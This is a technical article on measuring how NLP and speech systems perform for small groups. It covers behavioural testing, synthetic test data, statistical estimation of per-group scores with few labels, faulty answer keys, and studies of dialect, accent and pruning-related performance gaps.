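
In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on commercial sentiment classifiers. On sentences like "The food is not poor", Google's system failed 54.2% of the time, Amazon's 29.4% and Microsoft's 18.8%. Swapping one location for another changed Google's prediction in 20.8% of cases. BERT, a research model, always rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as negative when the adjective was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and as positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". The commercial systems passed that test, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that these systems were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

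Those systems are long out of date, but the results also show how much the source of the examples matters. BERT and its successor RoBERTa correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of real film-review sentences that contained a negation. They failed on 74.0% and 30.2% of templated sentences that put neutral words between the negation and the praise, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." In real reviews, other words often indicate the sentiment, so a model can score well without handling the negation. Hardly anybody writes sentences like the templated example, so a failure rate on templates can reveal a weakness but doesn't estimate how often users will run into it.

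CheckList found faults quickly. Microsoft's sentiment team, which already had its own benchmark for negation, came up with about 30 tests in a five-hour session, ran about 20 of them and found many bugs it hadn't known about. Ribeiro and colleagues then gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. The table shows averages per person.

| | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
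|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list of things to test. Adding templates multiplied the number of examples per test by 40 but yielded less than one extra bug per person, and with six people in each condition, that difference may be due to chance. The 198 sentences in a test are far from independent, so the simple standard-error formula would make a failure rate look much more precise than it is. Tan and colleagues add that people cannot guess which examples a system handles worst, so hand-written tests may overstate its reliability, and an automated search over variants is needed.

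### Rewriting and generating text with language models

*AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) estimates that writing five to seven templates by hand takes about an hour, and a comprehensive set takes half a day to two days. In its framework, a language model writes the templates, CheckList fills them in, and several models vote on whether each label is right. On average, the tests caught errors in 30.9% of sentiment cases and 34.6% of sentence-similarity cases, more than existing datasets and tools did. A high rate means the tests find bugs efficiently, but it is not an estimate of reliability, and wrong labels would also raise it. Voting also seems a weak safeguard for dialect, since models that all misread a construction will agree on the wrong label.

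Language models can also rewrite existing examples, whose correct answers the evaluator already knows. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had two models rephrase three benchmarks in the style of 1,200 personas, made by combining 100 short character descriptions with 12 attributes such as "teenager" or "college-graduate". A model then checked each rewrite, and the researchers discarded those that no longer contained the answer. The discards changed the mix of easy and hard questions, so the researchers reweighted the remaining questions to restore the original mix. They also had everything rephrased in standard American English, to separate the effect of style from the damage that any rephrasing does.

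Writing style affected scores. Qwen-3-32B scored 78% on common-sense questions with the best-performing personas and 73% with the worst, and 18% and 12% on data-science programming. Fourteen personas led to low scores for most of the ten models on all three benchmarks, and nine of those were described as "less than high school-educated". Truong and colleagues warn that the personas do not represent how real groups write. A low score shows that a model does poorly on another model's imitation of a poorly educated writer, which is a reason to collect text from real people with little schooling.

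Examples written entirely by a language model can be too easy. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two human-written reading tests, DROP and CondaQA (which is about negation). After much revision of the instructions, 89% of the generated DROP questions and 73% of the generated CondaQA questions were valid. NLP researchers often preferred the generated material to the human originals because it followed the guidelines more closely, but the generated material was generally easier. GPT-4o scored 84.1% on the generated CondaQA questions and 69.8% on the human ones. Out of five models, it ranked first on the generated version and last on the original. The samples were small, so some of this difference in ranking may be due to chance.

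A difference in difficulty is especially harmful when only one group's examples are synthetic. If an evaluator took the standard comments from real users and generated the minority-dialect ones, a 14-point advantage for generated text would hide more than half of the first filter's 25-point gap. Obtaining both groups' examples in the same way is safer, as Truong and colleagues did with their standard-English rewrites.

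*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which uses generated résumés to test hiring software, recommends generating them with a model from a different family than the one that ranks them. Otherwise, the rankings may partly reflect the ranking model's bias toward text in its own style.

Van Breugel and colleagues are more optimistic about synthetic test data for small groups. They train a generator on the entire real test set, use it to produce extra examples of the small group, and score the system on those. Training several generators independently gives an uncertainty range for the score. In their experiments, the synthetic examples gave more accurate estimates of small-group performance than the few real ones did. However, they worked mainly with tables of data, such as records of people's age and race. The generator also has no new information about the small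 group, so the method assumes that patterns from the rest of the data hold for that group too. Statistical estimators for groups with few labels often rely on a similar assumption.

Generated examples seem unlikely to represent dialect well, because a generator trained mostly on standard comments can't supply the phrases that only dialect speakers use. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) predicts, but does not test, that the average realism of synthetic survey respondents overstates their realism for the worst-represented subgroup, and that the gap widens as that subgroup's training data gets thinner. If that also holds for test comments, generated examples will be least trustworthy for the groups that are hardest to find in real data.

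### Oversampling for training

Developers also use "oversampling" to mean repeating rare examples in the training data, or giving them more weight, so that the system learns more from them. This changes the system, whereas oversampling a test set only changes how precisely an evaluator can measure it. Repeating examples can help in training, but it doesn't make a test more precise. If an evaluator copied the 40 minority-dialect comments until there were 500 and then applied the formula, they would report a margin of 4 points when the real one was still 14.

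Training can also tolerate more errors in the data than testing can. Gill and colleagues accept that imperfect synthetic data may improve training but call it "unacceptable for benchmarking". A few wrong labels among many training examples may do little harm, but each wrong label in a test set can cause a correct answer to be counted as a mistake. Test comments must also stay out of the training data, so a company that can find only 900 real comments in the minority dialect must decide how many to use for improving the filter and how many to keep for measuring it.

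## Scoring many groups from few labels

Oversampling gets expensive when there are many groups. Suppose the company's customers write comments in 30 languages, and it can pay readers to check 1,000 of the filter's decisions, or about 33 per language. If the filter is right 70% of the time in one language, the margin of error on that score is 16 points either way. The company can accept such margins or try to narrow them with a cheap automatic judge or the filter's scores in the other languages.

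### How many examples it takes to confirm a gap

Most NLP datasets don't record attributes such as gender, and adding them by hand is slow. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, therefore asked what an evaluator can conclude after annotating only part of the data. Count an error as 1 and a correct output as 0, so that the gap $\delta$ is one group's error rate minus the other's. Each annotated example then gives a crude estimate of the gap:

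$$\hat\delta_i = \frac{c_i\, f_i}{p_{g(i)}}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $f_i$ is +1 for the first group and −1 for the second, and $p_{g(i)}$ is the share of the example's group. The average of these values estimates the gap. In the earlier random draw of 1,000 comments, where the minority dialect has a 4% share, each error on that dialect counts as +25 and each error on the standard dialect as about −1, so the result depends mostly on about a dozen comments.

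Bernstein's inequality, a theorem about averages of bounded quantities, limits how far this average is likely to be from the true gap. It gives a 95% interval that extends a distance $t$ either way:

$$t = h + \sqrt{h^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2 \ln 40}{n}}, \qquad h = \frac{\ln 40}{3\gamma n}$$

where $n$ is the number of annotated examples, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the crude estimates and $\gamma$ is the smaller group's share. The 40 is 2 divided by the 5% chance of missing the true gap. Ethayarajh calls the method Bernstein-bounded unfairness.

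The interval is wider than it needs to be. For the first filter's 25-point gap, it extends 27 points either way, so an evaluator couldn't rule out that the filter treats both dialects equally. The ordinary standard-error formula gives 14 points. When Ethayarajh tried the method on ten genres of text, the interval contained the true gap every time, even with 100 examples. A 95% interval should miss about one time in 20.

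Ethayarajh then applied the formula to WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences for testing whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Some sentences fit gender stereotypes, such as doctors being men, and others go against them. If a system were 5 points more accurate on the stereotypical sentences, an evaluator would need at least 11,903 examples to call it biased with 95% confidence, 3.8 times as many as WinoBias has. With WinoBias, the evaluator could make that claim only if the gap were at least 9.75 points.

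These figures assume the largest possible variance, which would occur only if the system got every sentence wrong. For a system with a 20% error rate, the same formula gives about 2,450 examples, fewer than WinoBias contains. The ordinary formula gives at most about 1,540, but a test of that size would detect a true 5-point gap only half the time. Detecting it four times out of five requires up to about 3,100. WinoBias therefore seems roughly large enough to detect a 5-point gap. However, it has more than 1,500 examples in each of two groups, while a company with 1,000 labels across 30 languages has an average of about 33 per language.

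### The group's own score

The rest of this section concerns a slightly different shortage. The evaluator knows each example's group and has plenty of examples, but can only afford to have people grade some of them. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, treat the whole evaluation set as a fixed population and try to estimate the score that each group would get if people graded all of it. The simplest estimate is a weighted mean of the group's graded examples:

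$$\hat\theta_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j\in S_i} w_{ij}\,y_{ij}$$

Group $i$ has $N_i$ examples, and people grade a subset $S_i$ of them. The grade $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the system got example $j$ right and 0 if not. The weight $w_{ij}$ is one divided by the probability of choosing that example for grading. If every Amharic comment is equally likely to be chosen, the estimate is the share of graded Amharic comments that the filter got right. If the evaluator is twice as likely to choose a given long comment as a given short one, each graded long comment counts half as much as a graded short one.

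This estimate is right on average, but it uses only the group's own labels. If the filter got 28 of 40 graded Amharic comments right, its 70% accuracy estimate has the same 14-point margin of error as the dialect score from the random draw.

### Correcting a cheap judge

A language model can grade every comment cheaply, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that model judges make systematic errors, which may be more common in one part of a test set than in another. A judge that often misreads Amharic would give a wrong score for Amharic however many comments it graded.

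Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human grades to measure the judge's error and remove it. With $f_{ij}$ as the judge's grade, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_i^{\,\mathrm{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{\text{all } j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j\in S_i} w_{ij}\,(y_{ij}-f_{ij})$$

The first term is the judge's average over the whole group, and the second is the average difference between human and judge on the comments that both graded. Suppose the judge marks the filter right on 80% of 1,000 Amharic comments. On the 40 comments that people also graded, the judge marked it right on 33 (82.5%) and the people on 28 (70%). The judge's rate is 12.5 points too high on those comments, so the estimate for the group is 80% minus 12.5 points, or 67.5%. This is lower than the human graders' 70% because the 40 comments were slightly easier than the rest, going by the judge's grades. Kawano and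 colleagues note that survey statisticians have long called this method the difference estimator.

A bad judge can make the estimate worse than the human grades alone. The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's contribution by a number $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_i(\lambda) = \bar y_i + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_i^{\text{ all}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ graded}}\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

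With $\lambda = 0$ the evaluator ignores the judge, and with $\lambda = 1$ the result is plain PPI. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that the best $\lambda$ multiplies the variance of the human-only estimate by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. A judge therefore has to agree closely with people before it can replace much of their work. A correlation of 0.6 has the same effect as collecting about 1.6 times as many human labels, which reduces the Amharic margin from 14 points to 11. A correlation of 0.9 has the same effect as collecting about five times as many.

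Measuring the judge's error once, over all groups together, avoids relying on only 20 to 40 labels per group, but Emmenegger and colleagues show that it biases the scores when the judge's errors differ between groups. For each group, they use the other groups only to learn how the judge's scores translate into human ones, then measure the remaining error with the group's own labels. This beats ordinary tuning only when the relationship between the judge's scores and human scores is curved, because $\lambda$ already makes any straight-line adjustment.

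They tried it on 72 comparisons of chatbots' answers about the 2024 US election, such as whether a model answered differently once the user claimed to be a Democrat. Five people rated each of 40 pairs of answers per comparison, for a total of 14,400 ratings. The method gave narrower intervals than ordinary PPI. In a trial run with a second model in place of the human raters, choosing $\lambda$ from so few labels made the intervals too narrow, so they kept $\lambda$ at 1 for the human ratings. Kawano and colleagues instead calculate one $\lambda$ from all groups together. This is safer than pooling the judge's error, because each group's own labels still correct its score.

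### Borrowing from other groups

Government surveys face the same problem when only a few respondents live in each county. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) describes the methods that statisticians developed for it, called small area estimation, which cover subgroups as well as places. The standard model, which Fay and Herriot published in 1979, pulls each group's score towards a value predicted from all the groups:

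$$\tilde\theta_i = \gamma_i z_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,m_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the group's own estimate, $d_i$ is its squared standard error, $m_i$ is the prediction and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true scores around their predictions. The prediction can be the average group score, or it can come from a regression on something known about each group, such as the judge's average grade. The pull toward the prediction, which statisticians call shrinkage, is strongest for the groups with the fewest labels.

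Suppose the filter's average score across languages is 88%, and the true scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 6 points. Amharic's 70% has a standard error of 7.2 points, so $d_i$ is 52.5, $\sigma^2$ is 36 and $\gamma_i$ is 0.41. The shrunken score is 0.41 × 70 + 0.59 × 88, or about 81%. If the 70% had come from 500 comments instead of 40, $\gamma_i$ would be 0.90 and the score would rise to only 72%.

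If the filter handles Amharic about as well as other languages and scored low because of an unlucky sample of 40 comments, shrinking the estimate to 81% removes most of the error. But if the filter really is bad at Amharic, shrinkage makes the estimate too high.

### Two tests with known answers

Kawano and colleagues combine both ideas. They first correct each group's score with a tuned judge or other predictor, then shrink it. They tested this on two datasets in which every grade was known, so they could compare each estimate with the true score.

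The first came from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The researchers estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, using a random 10% of 9,324 questions, or about 27 per type. They tried three easily obtained predictors: the answers of a model specialised in mathematics, the answers of a small general model, and each question's past difficulty, meaning the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered it correctly. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points, averaged over 100 random samples.

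| Method | Mathematics model | Small general model | Past difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's own mean | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Plain PPI | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned correction | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Shrinkage of the own mean | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Tuned correction, then shrinkage | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, also borrowing within each benchmark | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The best predictor reduced the typical error from 0.082 to 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a useful gain, but doubling the number of labels and using each group's own mean did slightly better, at 0.056. Few evaluators have such a predictor. A company testing a system on new Amharic comments has no record of how thousands of earlier systems did on them, so the first two columns are probably a better guide for it.

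Shrinking towards the plain average, without a predictor, barely helped, with an error of 8.0 points, presumably because the task types differ so much that the average is a poor estimate for any one of them. The two weaker predictors correlated about equally with phi-4's results on single questions, at 0.31 and 0.33, but the general model was more useful for shrinkage. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its average for a task type was a poor guide to phi-4's. An evaluator choosing a judge should therefore check both how often it is right and how well it ranks groups.

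The second dataset, PRISM, has 68,371 chatbot responses that 1,500 participants rated from 1 to 100 for satisfaction. Kawano and colleagues treated the responses as the traffic of a single service and estimated average satisfaction for 63 groups, one for each combination of 21 models and three types of conversation. They sampled 10% of the ratings, about 108 per group. They used GPT-5-nano as the judge, and it predicted all the ratings for about six dollars. Its predictions correlated only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with the group averages.

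The typical error was 2.5 points with each group's own mean, 2.4 after the tuned correction, and 2.3 with shrinkage added. It fell to 1.5 when the researchers added three facts about each response: its length, whether it answered the opening message, and whether the participant had preferred it to the alternatives. That preference is itself a human judgement, and preferred responses had an average rating of 81.7, compared with 54.1 for the others, so the gain should be smaller for a service that doesn't ask users to choose between answers. In the quarter of groups with the least precise scores, which also had the least satisfied users, the intervals shrank from about 15 points wide to 7.

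An evaluator without the true scores can choose a method by five-fold cross-validation, which fits each method to four fifths of the labels, compares its estimates with the scores on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. Because the held-out scores are also noisy, this procedure made the chosen method's error on PRISM look four times as large as it was. Kawano and colleagues derived a correction for that noise, which brought the reported error to 1.07 times the true error.

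### Labels that are not a random sample

All of these estimates assume that the evaluator knows each example's probability of being chosen for labeling. In a live service, reviewers often see outputs that users complained about or software flagged, and nobody knows those probabilities.

Kawano and colleagues imitated this with PRISM. They made rejected responses about twice as likely to enter the sample as preferred ones, then analysed the ratings as if the sample were random. The correlation between being in the sample and the rating was only about 0.03, but the estimates stayed too low as the number of labels grew. The intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true value less and less often. PPI did not fix the problem because the judge's predictions differed by only about 5 points between preferred and rejected responses, while the participants' ratings differed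 by 28. The predictions therefore barely reflected the skew in the sample.

The same would happen if the company scored its filter on reviewed complaints. If the filter is right on 70% of Amharic comments but its mistakes are twice as likely to reach a reviewer, the expected score is 54%. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 1,000 would shrink the margin of error from 10 points to 3, but the expected score would still be 54%. Comparisons between groups would also be biased, because a group whose members seldom complain will look better served than it is. The complaint forms that Tan and colleagues recommend are a good way to discover failures, but a company shouldn't calculate scores from them.

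### Whether shrinkage hides the exceptional group

Shrinkage treats unusual scores as probably due to chance, so it may hide the very groups that an evaluator is looking for. Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, give the probability that a 95% shrinkage interval contains a group's true score $\theta_i$:

$$\Phi(a+b)-\Phi(a-b), \quad a=\frac{\sqrt{d_i}\,(\theta_i-m_i)}{\sigma^2}, \quad b=1.96\sqrt{1+\frac{d_i}{\sigma^2}}$$

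where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the filter's true accuracy on Amharic is 70%, the interval from 40 comments contains it only 29% of the time. For a language whose true score equals the 88% average, the figure is 99%. The interval earns its 95% label only as an average over groups.

The coverage that Kawano and colleagues report doesn't answer this objection, because it is also an average over groups. Between 93% and 95% of their leaderboard intervals contained the true score, but if 33 task types had 95% coverage and one had 29%, the average would still be 93%. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, found that shrinkage reduced squared error by 30% on average and made intervals 20% narrower, but they also averaged coverage over subgroups. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical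 Bayes Confidence Intervals*, offer intervals that don't require the true scores to be normally distributed. For any fixed set of groups, however, these intervals guarantee coverage only on average.

A more direct test comes from medicine. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, simulated trials of a drug that worked in every subgroup of patients except one. Depending on the settings, the shrinkage intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time on average, but only 73% to 93% of the time in the subgroup where the drug didn't work. Shrinkage made the drug look better in that subgroup than it was, so the objection is right about the size of the problem.

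Shrinkage made the exceptional subgroup easier to find, however. The shrunken estimates correctly ranked it as the worst in 63% to 67% of trials, compared with only 51% for the raw estimates. Raw estimates for small subgroups vary widely, so one of them often ranks last by chance, and shrinkage pulls those estimates back the most. The exceptional subgroup contained 30% of the patients, and a much smaller one would presumably have been harder to find with either method.

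It therefore seems sensible to use shrunken scores to decide which groups need more labels, then collect them and report each group's own score. A better prediction $m_i$ also helps. If the prediction from the judge's grades had been 75% for Amharic rather than 88%, the interval would contain the true 70% about 98% of the time. Using the judge's grades this way fails if the judge and the filter both have trouble with Amharic, which is quite likely if both were trained on similar text.

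Burris and Hoff propose an interval that keeps its 95% coverage for every group. An ordinary interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing on each side, but theirs splits the 5% unevenly, based on the score predicted from the other groups. It is shorter on average when the group's score is close to that prediction and longer when it is far away, which is a reasonable tradeoff if the exceptional groups matter most.

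### Wrong answer keys

More labels don't help if the labels are wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 15 benchmarks that developers had mostly stopped using because models scored so highly. They gave the questions to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected the faulty answers, removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

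On eight of the 14 text benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from flaws in the benchmark. On SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, excluding these errors lowered the average number per model from 18.8 to 4.3. In high-school mathematics, though, only 5% of the errors came from the benchmark. Some of the real errors followed a clear pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models chose the first event more than 85% of the time. The models date from January 2025 or earlier. Newer models make fewer real errors, so the share of their errors that comes from the benchmark should be larger.

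In a group of 27 examples, one wrong answer in the key can change the score by almost 4 points. The bigger danger is that the key has more errors for some groups than for others. If a share $e$ of the yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, a system with true accuracy $a$ gets a measured score of $a(1-e)+(1-a)e$. Suppose the filter is 95% accurate in both English and Amharic, but 2% of the English labels and 15% of the Amharic labels are wrong because the company found few good readers of Amharic. The filter would score 93.2% in English and 81.5% in Amharic, a false gap of nearly 12 points. PPI would reproduce this gap, since it corrects the judge towards the faulty labels. Errors in group labels, by contrast, tend to shrink gaps.

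Small groups are at least quick to recheck. If the filter appears to be wrong on 12 of 40 Amharic comments, a second reader can go through all 12 in a few minutes. But rechecking only the apparent failures can only raise the score, because it leaves in place any wrong labels that match the filter's output. Running several systems and reading every comment that any of them appears to get wrong, as Vendrow and colleagues did, catches some of those labels too. They acknowledge that this method misses a bad question when every model's answer matches the key. That may well happen more often in Amharic than in English, if the models all make the same mistakes as a careless annotator.

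## What per-attribute scores show that averages hide

A system can fail on a small group without lowering its average score much. To see whether real systems do this, researchers have scored language models and speech recognisers separately for each group. They found large differences between groups in many cases and small or shrinking differences in others.

### Models with the same average

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pre-trained BERT and were trained on the same dataset, MNLI. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

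On held-out MNLI examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. With 9,815 examples, the 95% interval around a single score is about 1.5 points wide, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The copies also made mostly the same mistakes, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. This works for many pairs but fails when, for example, the second sentence swaps the subject and object. The table shows accuracy on the five kinds of pair where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

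| Kind of pair | Example of a false inference | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist, so the artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors, so the doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw, so the banker called the tourists | 9% | 33% | 67% |
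| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists, so the presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers, so the senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A developer who trained one copy and checked its MNLI score could have ended up with any of these models. Such sentences are presumably so rare in MNLI that accuracy on them hardly affects the overall score.

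The average over HANS would also have hidden most of this. The copies averaged 96% to 99% on the three categories where a shortcut gives the right answer, and 28%, 5% and 13% on the three where it doesn't. They were applying shortcuts quite consistently, but the equally weighted average of the six categories is about 57%, slightly better than chance.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy. A developer who selects on held-out accuracy alone then gets an arbitrary one of these models. D'Amour and colleagues retrained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing choices such as the random seed, and found underspecification in all four areas.

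They distinguish this from a structural failure, where a shortcut does improve held-out accuracy. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Using the ink improves accuracy for every retrained copy, so every copy should fail on unmarked skin. McCoy and colleagues' results seem to include both patterns. All 100 copies failed on passives, so training another copy would be pointless, and the developer probably needs different training data. For swapped subjects and objects, the developer could train several copies and keep the best, as long as they retested it on new examples.

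Per-attribute scores therefore apply only to the trained copy they were measured on. If the company retrains its comment filter on the same data, the 94% average may barely change, but the company would have to measure the 70% score on the minority dialect again.

McCoy and colleagues trained each copy of BERT for three passes over the data. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that training for more than ten passes significantly improves BERT's HANS scores, so short training explains some of the failures. Averages can also be less stable than they were on MNLI. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 (a standard deviation of 3.6 points) across five seeds on COPA, a test of causal reasoning.

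In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on newer models, with three runs each instead of 100. They trained each model on 128 examples from one dataset of sentence pairs and tested it on seven others. The largest version of OLMo 2, an open model from 2024, scored 98.0% on SNLI, the dataset it was trained on, and 66.7% on HANS. Across the three runs, its scores had a spread of 0.1 points on SNLI but 5.8 on SciTail, a set of science questions.

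The older model OPT scored 96.1% on SNLI, slightly below OLMo 2. It scored higher than OLMo 2 on SciTail (76.8% to 60.7%) but lower on PAWS (49.7% to 69.6%), which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences. Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether a model that did better on one outside test than its SNLI score predicted would do better on another. It did better or worse depending on the model. An evaluator therefore can't use a good score on one attribute as evidence about the others.

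Averaging over repeated runs can also hide differences. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models of the same size that were trained on addition and differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, one that did well on longer sums than those in training and one that didn't, so the mean of all the runs would describe neither cluster.

### Gaps that persist as averages rise

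Yang tested whether better models close these gaps without special effort, using ReDial, the set of reasoning problems that Lin, Mao and colleagues had speakers of African American English (AAE) rewrite. The table shows the average over programming, logic, mathematics and planning when the models reasoned step by step. The last column is the error rate on the AAE version divided by the error rate on the standard version.

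| Model | Standard English | AAE | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 1.12 |
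| Llama 3, 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 1.13 |

Every model did worse on the African American English (AAE) version, even when Yang prompted them to answer without reasoning first. A model's average score doesn't show how large this gap is. The larger Qwen model scores 11 points higher than the smaller one in standard English, but its dialect gap is almost three times as wide. The three strongest models have the highest ratios of AAE errors to standard English errors. GPT-5.5 makes about a third more errors in AAE than in standard English, while Llama 8B makes 13% more.

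Still, an AAE speaker is much better off with GPT-5.5, which solves 88.0% of the AAE problems, than with Llama 8B, which solves 50.2%. Switching from Llama 8B to GPT-5.5 helps far more than closing either model's gap would.

The margin of error on GPT-5.5's gap is about 2.3 points if the two versions are treated as independent samples, and probably less because they contain the same problems. So its 3.1-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.5- and 1.6-point gaps of two other models could be. Results on single tasks vary more. Llama 70B scored 81.2% on programming in both dialects, and Qwen 8B scored higher in AAE on planning (74.7% vs. 68.9%), though on only 225 problems.

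These scores don't show how fast the gap has changed since Lin, Mao and colleagues found an average drop of 6.8 points in 2024. Yang rebuilt the problems from their original sources, corrected errors in them and made the planning task considerably harder.

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings that none of the systems' developers had used in their own published tests. For each set, the researchers subtracted the error rate on standard US or southern British English from the rate on the accent with the highest error rate.

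Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap across the eight sets of recordings ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over the period in only two sets. In one, the system that handled Vietnamese-accented English best still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap widened again over the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the 9-point average for the whole period.

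The other six gaps may still have shrunk. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so this test misses moderate improvements. The systems also had different purposes. Some of the later ones came from projects to cover more than 1,000 languages, and their developers may have accepted somewhat worse English. Still, the results show that a buyer can't assume a newer system has a smaller gap.

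Metzger and colleagues also looked at setbacks, where a later system did worse on an accent than an earlier one. On one set of recordings, the average setback raised the error rate by 14.1 points for speakers whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda, and by 2.7 points for US speakers. In the worst case, the error rate for Nkore speakers rose by 65 points between a version of OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS. Setbacks were significantly larger for the minority accent in six of the eight sets of recordings. Part of this difference may only reflect the minority accent's higher initial error rate. If errors rise by half for everyone, a 5% error rate goes up by 2.5 points and a 30% rate by 15.

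The developers' choice of tests may explain this. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports, and only 12 used data chosen partly for its range of accents. Every developer tested on mainstream US English. A team would therefore notice a setback for US speakers before release, but could easily miss one for Nkore speakers.

### An average that improves while a group loses

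Developers often shrink a trained model to make it cheaper to run, for example by pruning, which removes parts of the network. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) pruned a speech recogniser made of two existing models: Whisper, which turns the audio into numbers, and the language model Qwen2.5, which turns those numbers into text. The researchers removed Whisper's top layers two at a time. After each cut, they retrained the small component that connects the two models, without using any information about the speakers' groups.

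They tested the results on Fair-Speech, a set of 26,417 recordings whose speakers reported their own ethnicity. The table gives word error rates for the largest version of Whisper.

| Group | Recordings | All 32 layers | 2 removed | 6 removed | 8 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3,854 | 13.7% | 13.1% | 22.2% | 26.5% |
| Native Hawaiian | 969 | 13.4% | 13.7% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| Hispanic | 2,811 | 20.0% | 19.2% | 27.5% | 33.9% |
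| White | 5,619 | 20.6% | 20.1% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| Native American | 4,616 | 21.5% | 19.0% | 29.0% | 33.5% |
| Middle Eastern and North African | 749 | 23.0% | 22.3% | 34.2% | 37.3% |
| Black | 7,799 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 42.8% | 51.0% |
| All | 26,417 | 21.6% | 21.1% | 32.0% | 37.6% |

Removing two layers made the system smaller and lowered its average error rate by 0.5 points, but it raised the rate for Black speakers, which was already the highest of any group, by 0.9 points. Weighting each group's change by its share of the recordings roughly reproduces the average change and shows that most of the improvement came from Native American speakers. Their change lowered the average by 0.44 points and the other five groups' changes lowered it by 0.29 in total, while the change for Black speakers raised it by about 0.27.

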